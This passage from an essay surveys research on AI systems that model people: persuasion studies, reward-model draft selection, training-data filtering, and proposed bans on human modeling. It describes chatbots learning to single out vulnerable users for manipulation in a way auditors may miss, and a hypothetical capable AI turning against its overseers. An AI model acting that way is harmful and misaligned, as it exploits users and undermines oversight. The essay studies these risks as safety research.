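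Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can persuade people effectively without planning around what they think, but their samples of human listeners were small. The 94 percent comes from 18 games, and its difference from 43 percent is not statistically significant under looser rules for excluding games. The role-play listeners' choices also don't look like the result of manipulation. In 19 percent of games, they chose something that served their assigned preferences better than the program's choice would have, and they never chose anything worse.

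Giving o3 information about the listener's mental states is like giving the planner build an accurate record of Ana. This information clearly helped o3 against a listener who revealed nothing unless asked. There is weaker evidence that it helps against human listeners, who reveal more.

o3 was released in 2025, and its advantage over human persuaders was no fluke. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, on social and political issues. It reports that AI out-persuaded the experts, whereas early systems were no more persuasive than people on average. But a debater can win by knowing the subject better, so this result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from modeling the listener.

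### Giving a system a model of its listener

Engineers can also build a model of the listener and let a persuader use it. In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a network to imitate people's choices in simple laboratory games. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first one's choices. After this training, the adversary could also influence real players.

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) tested persuasion in conversations instead of games. Its persuader, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, first generates objections the listener might have, and a separate module then predicts how far the listener agrees with each. The persuader did better than much larger language models, including GPT-4o, with a relative gain of 39.4 percent. The listeners were also language models, so the result may not carry over to people. The persuader was also trained in persuasion,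 so the modules may not explain the whole gain.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with human listeners. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

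In one experiment, the researchers tried two ways of making language models more persuasive. First, they trained a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Second, they trained a separate network, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change at each turn. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

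The reward model is an explicit human model, and the system searches its predictions much as the planner build does. On two open Llama models, the reward model added an average of 2.3 points to the change in people's opinions. Imitation added 0.3 points, which could have been chance. With the reward model, the smaller Llama (8 billion parameters) shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6. That was at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

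The reward model added less to the leading commercial models, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies differ less from one another, which gives the reward model less to choose between. By the earlier bell-curve calculation, choosing from 1,000 drafts instead of 12 could roughly double the gain.

This is the best available evidence that a separate human model makes knowledge of people more usable for persuasion. The comparison is confounded, though, because the reward model learned from six times as many conversations as the imitation method. Imitation is also a weak stand-in for the ratings build, since it learns only by copying successful conversations.

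Ordinary training, with no separate component, can increase persuasion at least as much as the reward model did. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, a larger difference than the average gain from the reward model. The two versions are about the same size and differ in the training OpenAI gave them after they had learned to predict text.

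### How much personal information adds

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their systems information about each listener. In some conversations, the prompt included the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained the chatbot or the reward model on this information and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. Across these methods, personal information added only 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

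One explanation is that knowing the individual matters little in a short political argument. But the chatbots without personal information could still infer a good deal about people from what they wrote during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. The experiment therefore measures how much an explicit record adds to whatever implicit user model the chatbot already forms, not how much a user model helps in total.

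Much of the persuasion also seems to come from knowledge of the subject rather than of people. The most effective instruction, which told the chatbot to provide facts and evidence, had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple request to be persuasive. Psychological techniques such as moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple request. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A chatbot that persuades people with false claims is manipulating them, and it may need only a crude model of people to do so.

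In 2025, Salvi and colleagues found a larger effect of personal information in debates between people and GPT-4. They reported it as a change in the odds that people would agree more with their opponent, which can't be compared directly with points on a 100-point scale. Both studies also measured opinions on public issues, not whether people could be persuaded to act. If a company wants to keep Ana subscribed, it may gain more from knowing that she panics before exams than a political chatbot gains from knowing her age and party. The assistant would also talk to her for months, so it could learn more about her and have more chances to use what it learned. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the change in opinion remained a month later, without further persuasion.

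### Learning whom to manipulate

The stories about Mary test whether a network uses the information it holds without being trained to. Training on user feedback, by contrast, directly rewards replies that use information about the user. Through such training, the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to single out the few users who rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits.

This is strong evidence that implicit knowledge of people can be used for manipulation, at least when a language model plays the users. Targeting vulnerable users also makes the manipulation harder to notice. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The auditor would have to read about 150 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

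The ratings build might be just as manipulative as the planner build in familiar situations but slower to find a way to exploit students in unfamiliar ones, because it has no simulated student to test new strategies on.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a human model's form. When Moore and colleagues showed o3 the listener's preferences, they changed how much information it had as well as where that information came from. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model had more training data than the imitation method. No published experiment seems to compare the same system with and without a separate human model when both versions predict people equally well.

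Researchers could compare explicit and implicit models by starting with two copies of the same language model and one set of records of how people responded to messages. They would use the records to train a separate predictor for the first copy, and to train the second copy itself. After checking that the two versions predicted new people's reactions equally well, they would give both the same goal and computing power. The listeners would have to be real people, and the goal would have to conflict with their interests in some harmless way, such as getting them to pick the smaller of two prizes.

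Researchers would find it hard to establish that the second copy was equally accurate. They could ask it to predict a listener's reaction, but the stories about Mary show that a network can answer one question about a person correctly and fail to use the same information in the next. Conversely, a network trained on feedback could respond skillfully to vulnerable listeners but answer direct questions about them poorly. Researchers would therefore need to check the second copy's activations for information about the listener, as well as its answers.

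The experiment would also need many participants. If it measured opinion on a 100-point scale and responses had a standard deviation of 20 points, it would need about 6,400 people per version to detect a 1-point difference between the two versions. That is feasible for a study as large as Hackenburg and colleagues', but some of Moore and colleagues' comparisons used only a few dozen games.

If the version with the separate predictor still manipulated people more successfully, the separation would be the likely cause. If the two did equally well, the reward model's advantage over imitation probably came from its larger set of conversations or from choosing among 12 drafts. A chatbot could also choose among drafts by rating its own replies.

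## What follows for designs that forbid models of people

Cutting human modeling out of a trained network damages other abilities, and nobody has yet shown that designers can confine such modeling to one component. Some researchers have proposed the more radical solution of building AI systems that never model people or do so only crudely. This can't work for the student assistant, which has to predict students, but it might work for a system that designs bridges.

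### Three proposals

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Garrabrant and Kumar ask safety researchers to put more effort into AI that works without human models, alongside methods that rely on them. Researchers could promote kinds of AI that are less likely to develop human models by default. They could also work on safety methods that don't need such models, such as measuring a system's side effects or keeping it contained. Garrabrant and Kumar think designers should decide early whether modeling people is a good idea, then build systems that do it either very well or not at all.

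In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger discussed STEM AI, a design that would do advanced work in science, technology, engineering and mathematics without modeling people. Hubinger, who later hoped to remove human modeling from trained networks, called the design's narrowness a potentially major concern. Whether a narrow system can compete depends on whether truly general AI is feasible in practice and whether the economy needs it.

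The oldest of the three is the "behaviorist genie", which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) used in *Epistemic exclusion* as an example of an AI that avoids modeling some part of reality. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the website Arbital, describes one that understands materials and machines well but models minds only in approved, simplified ways. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. The restriction should make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers, and should prevent it from simulating a person in so much detail that the simulation could itself suffer.

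### What a ban can forbid

A rule against human models could forbid a component that models people, the data and tasks that teach a system about people, or the ability to predict them.

| Ban on | How to check it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Read the design | Query logs and safeguards that need a named variable | Training produces an implicit model |
| Data and tasks | Inspect what goes into training | Other skills that the same material teaches | The system learns about people from what remains, or later |
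| The ability | Test the finished system | Every job that requires predicting people | Tests miss the ability |

A ban on components is the easiest to enforce. An inspector examining the planner build would find the user-state component and could order the company to remove it. The ratings build would pass unchanged, although it also models students.

Suppose the company removes the component and trains the assistant on students' exam results instead. Half the students are panicking. An hour of practice problems raises calm students' scores by 6 points and panicking students' by 1, while a worked example raises everyone's by 3. If the assistant gives everyone the same advice, the best it can do is recommend practice problems, for an average gain of 3.5 points. The average rises to 4.5 if it can tell the two groups apart and recommend worked examples only to the panicking students. Training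 therefore rewards the assistant for developing an implicit human model to replace the explicit one.

The company would also lose its query logs, and it could no longer use the path-specific objective, which needs a named variable for Ana's fear. When a task rewards knowledge of people, banning only explicit components tends to leave an implicit human model, which is harder to inspect. Knowledge of people helps little in transistor design, so an implicit model is less likely to replace the component there, but the designers had little reason to build the component anyway.

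### Emotion recognition in European law

The EU AI Act has a similar gap. It bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. But it defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving, and the words of Ana's message are not biometric data.

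The clause that sets out the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the Act's definition to it. On this reading, the ban stops a school's assistant from inferring Ana's stress from her typing rhythm, but not from what she writes. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could still read the ban more broadly. For now, a company could remove the webcam from its product and keep either build.

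Other parts of the Act apply to manipulation regardless of what data a system uses. But law professor Martin Skladany points out in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* that the Act may permit even techniques that exploit compulsive habits, as long as they don't cause significant harm.

### Tasks that teach about people

Designers who want a system to know little about people can start by choosing a task that doesn't involve them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its training included almost no information about people, so it had almost nothing to build a human model from. Language models are at the other extreme, because they learn by predicting what people wrote. *Thoughts on Human Models* draws a similar contrast between an AI trained in a virtual world that a program generates and one trained on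 human text and video.

Go suits this approach because a computer can check who won without asking anyone. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant hoped to turn some engineering problems, such as how to build a quantum computer, into mathematical questions whose answers a computer could check in the same way. Shah agreed that this can work for some science, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But Shah would bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, since the system would need something like evolution to discover how to reason. Garrabrant acknowledged that such a system might also be risky because it might reason in ways that people find alien and hard to follow.

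Even a well-chosen task carries some information about people, as Garrabrant and Kumar admit. A transit network exists to serve passengers, so its designers must specify details such as seat heights and acceptable waiting times, which show how tall and how patient people are. Abstract puzzles reveal less, but a system that solves thousands of them may learn what the people who wrote them find difficult. Puzzles reveal more if the designers chose them to represent a human problem. Physical surroundings also contain evidence of what people want, such as a fence around a flower bed, which suggests that somebody doesn't want it trampled.

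Leakage of this kind makes a total ban unrealistic, but not every leak is dangerous. Knowing how long passengers will wait for a bus would do little to help a system frighten Ana. A workable rule would have to limit how much a system may learn about people and what kinds of things it may learn, which is harder to write than a rule against learning anything about them.

### Filtering the training data

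Most current systems are first trained on human text, so a ban on data would have to remove some of that text. Skladany proposes a law against training AI on behavioral economics and neuroscience. The law would exclude, for example, research on framing effects, which shows how the wording of a choice changes what people choose. AI companies would have to document what they removed and let inspectors examine random samples of their data. Governments could also pay hackers to find forbidden material in finished systems.

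Experiments on other topics show that filtering can work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first flagged documents containing two or more suspicious terms. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8 percent of the main training set. In another version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

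The filtered networks did no better than chance on a test that asked about dangerous biology without showing the answer choices, but on unrelated subjects they did about as well as an unfiltered network. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the forbidden subject, more than ten times as much as networks that the researchers had protected after training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed a much broader subject, medicine, from the training data by deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. A page about crops could then lose a sentence on vaccines and keep the rest. Their largest network, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered network trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and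 filtering slightly lowered its score on biology. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing power only about thirtyfold.

Both methods worked better in larger networks. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in networks that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing all viral proteins from the training data had little effect on how well the networks handled other proteins.

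But retraining on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, even in the largest network. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain, since the datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

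### Whether filtering would work for knowledge of people

Someone who wanted to restore a network's knowledge of people wouldn't face that obstacle. The company collects suitable data every day, because each conversation with a student shows how students react.

There is also far more text to filter out about people than about a subject like virology. Suppose a filter removes 99 percent of the targeted text from a training set of 500 billion tokens. If the forbidden subject makes up a quarter of a percent of the set, as virology did in Roland and colleagues' experiments, 12.5 million relevant tokens get through. If half of all text teaches something about people, 2.5 billion get through, twice as much as the entire virology collection before filtering. A network can learn something even from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases in English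 documents.

A network can also learn about an excluded subject from related ones. When Maiwald and colleagues enlarged their networks from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, even those never trained on viral proteins got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations. They improved about 36 percent as much as networks trained on unfiltered data, presumably because viral proteins have much in common with other proteins. What students do before exams has at least as much in common with what people do in history books, recipes and software manuals, so a network might learn about students from those texts.

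O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a small share of documents teaches, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for the second part. Its experiments added examples of well-behaved AI to the training text to try to improve a network's own behavior. Also filtering out other discussion of AI improved that behavior only marginally further.

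Human modeling includes specific facts, such as the finding that people fear losses more than they value gains, and broad skills, such as recognizing panic in a student's message. A filter could target the facts, but the skills can be learned from all sorts of text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, notes that keyword filters remove specific facts fairly easily, while abstract concepts require filters that use trained models. Skladany's law would therefore remove textbook knowledge of human weaknesses more easily than practical knowledge of them. Skladany concedes that an AI might rediscover the same weaknesses from the way people communicate, but thinks this is no reason to give it the research.

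Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested two families of language models at successive stages of training. The models did better than chance on false-belief stories only relatively late in training, and only if they were large enough and had trained on enough text. They generally learned to keep track of the situation in a story first. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that reasoning about beliefs builds on general reading ability rather than coming from a small set of documents. Later training on instructions and preferred answers improved the skill further, so a ban would have to cover that data too.

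*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) suggests a more direct experiment, which is to train networks on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" and compare their theory of mind. No such experiment seems to have been published. Even if removing the words had a large effect, a network could still learn theory of mind from stories that don't use them, such as one in which Tom looks for his keys where he left them.

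Filtering out half of all text would also limit what a network can learn. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, networks learned best from unfiltered data, even when it included low-quality text. The study wasn't about safety, but it suggests that a large network can learn something useful from almost any text its designers throw away.

Finally, a filter controls what a network learns in training, not what it reads afterward. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered networks answered questions about dangerous biology well. Ana gives the assistant such a passage whenever she describes how she feels. The existing experiments therefore support filtering out specific research on persuasion, but give little reason to expect a filter to keep a language model from learning to model people.

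### Testing for the ability itself

A ban on the ability to predict people would cover both explicit and implicit models. It would also rule out the student assistant and any other product that has to anticipate its users. According to Arbital, an AI that can't understand minds also can't help much with working out what people value, or with research on making other AI systems safe.

Inspectors would have to show that a system lacks the ability to model people, and the available tests are poor at this. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open language models on stories about characters with true or false beliefs. The models were more inclined to attribute a false belief when the story said that John "thinks" something than when it said where John looks. Rivière and Jones found that "thinks" had this effect even when the character knew the truth. Whether a network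 passes an inspection might therefore depend on which verb the test uses. Probes don't solve the problem, since a probe that finds nothing may have missed the ability.

It is also unclear how much the ban would have to cover. In the 2021 conversation, an audience member asked whether the ban would allow reasoning about agents in general, without any facts about people. A system that reasoned this way might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Shah thought that a ban meant to prevent this should cover general reasoning about agents. Garrabrant found such reasoning less frightening than reasoning about people, but worried that a system might need it to do anything very powerful.

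Yudkowsky pointed out in 2015 that the difficulty is broader, because most facts are linked to many others. An AI that must not model people still has to predict a world full of things people do. If it works on electricity grids, it will notice that demand jumps at certain times, and the best explanation involves people cooking dinner.

### Shah's objections

Shah's first objection is that a system without human models would be much less useful. In a comment on the 2019 post, Shah wrote that a useful AI needs enough information to pick out the behavior people want from everything it could do. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities. If there are about a million possible behaviors, 20 bits are enough to identify one. Designers who provide only 10 bits, to avoid revealing too much about people, leave about a thousand possibilities, most of which may be useless or harmful.

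Developers who accepted this loss would have to compete with others who didn't. Shah thought the plan could work only with strong global coordination, or if one developer got far ahead and used its system to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The second route looks especially hard, because the system would have to help do this without predicting how society would respond. Christiano, commenting on Arbital's entry, found it hard to believe that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier, because an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people already has something badly wrong with it.

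The other objection is that a capable system could learn about people later. Shah thought a STEM AI might be the safer option if it were only somewhat smarter than people, because it would know too little about them to deceive them. But a far more intelligent system with goals of its own might study the world to get more resources and quickly learn how people think. It could then turn against its overseers. Shah hoped that a system trained under close human oversight would be trying to help by the time it became that intelligent.

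Garrabrant didn't want to rely on such systems forever. They would do a limited job, such as inventing a way to scan brains, and people would still have to solve the harder problem afterward. Garrabrant also argued that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, that no available plan seemed likely to succeed, and that even a small chance of success justified more research on the neglected approach. Shah didn't object to postponing the problem, but guessed that the approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah still favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, however the technical research turned out.

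The filtering experiments bear on the second objection, although none of them involved a system that learned on its own initiative. O'Brien and colleagues' networks could use forbidden facts as soon as a prompt contained them, so a system can start using information about people well before anyone retrains it. But the same networks were slow to relearn the subject thoroughly. If learning to manipulate people is similarly slow, overseers might have time to notice it, though the much more capable system Shah was worried about would probably need less time.

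### Permitting one component

Designers could instead permit human modeling in one isolated component and forbid it everywhere else. One version of Arbital's genie would do this by recognizing when a problem requires modeling a mind and passing it to a class of approved models. This design requires human models that are clearly safe and a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person, including indirect attempts through things that people affect.

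In another version, human monitors approve each new subject that the AI wants to model. Arbital's entry warns that this could become unmanageable if the AI proposed a new subject involving people every second. If each check took one minute, handling the 86,400 daily requests would require 180 monitors working eight-hour shifts.

The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering would be an advantage here, because a planner trained on filtered data could still use the facts that the component gave it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for dangerous biology, in which a provider keeps the knowledge in a separate database and lets its AI consult it only for trusted users.

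Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a filtered planner might also be able to detect when to consult the component. Their filtered networks could be made to distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as an unfiltered one, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a planner that had little information about people might recognize a question about Ana but not whether it concerned her knowledge of fractions or her fears. The component would then have to select which questions to answer.

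In the student assistant, designers could go further and replace the planner with a few lines of fixed code that multiply each chance of success by the expected gain and pick the largest result. This code can't learn anything about Ana. But something has to write the replies, and a language model that writes well for anxious students encodes a lot of information about them. The designers would have to put that model inside the fence too, along with nearly all of the system's intelligence. The company would still have to limit how many drafts the code may compare and what it may maximize.

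Fencing off the model of people would protect more in a system that designs bridges. Most of its reasoning concerns steel, wind and traffic loads, and only a small component would need to interpret what the client wants. Inspectors could treat any reasoning about people outside that component as a warning sign. Skladany would similarly allow specialized educational tools to use research on human behavior, as long as a firewall separates them from other AI programs and the internet.

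If the planner outside the fence is a trained network, further training could lead it to model people itself, so the designers would have to keep it fixed or repeat their checks whenever they train it again.
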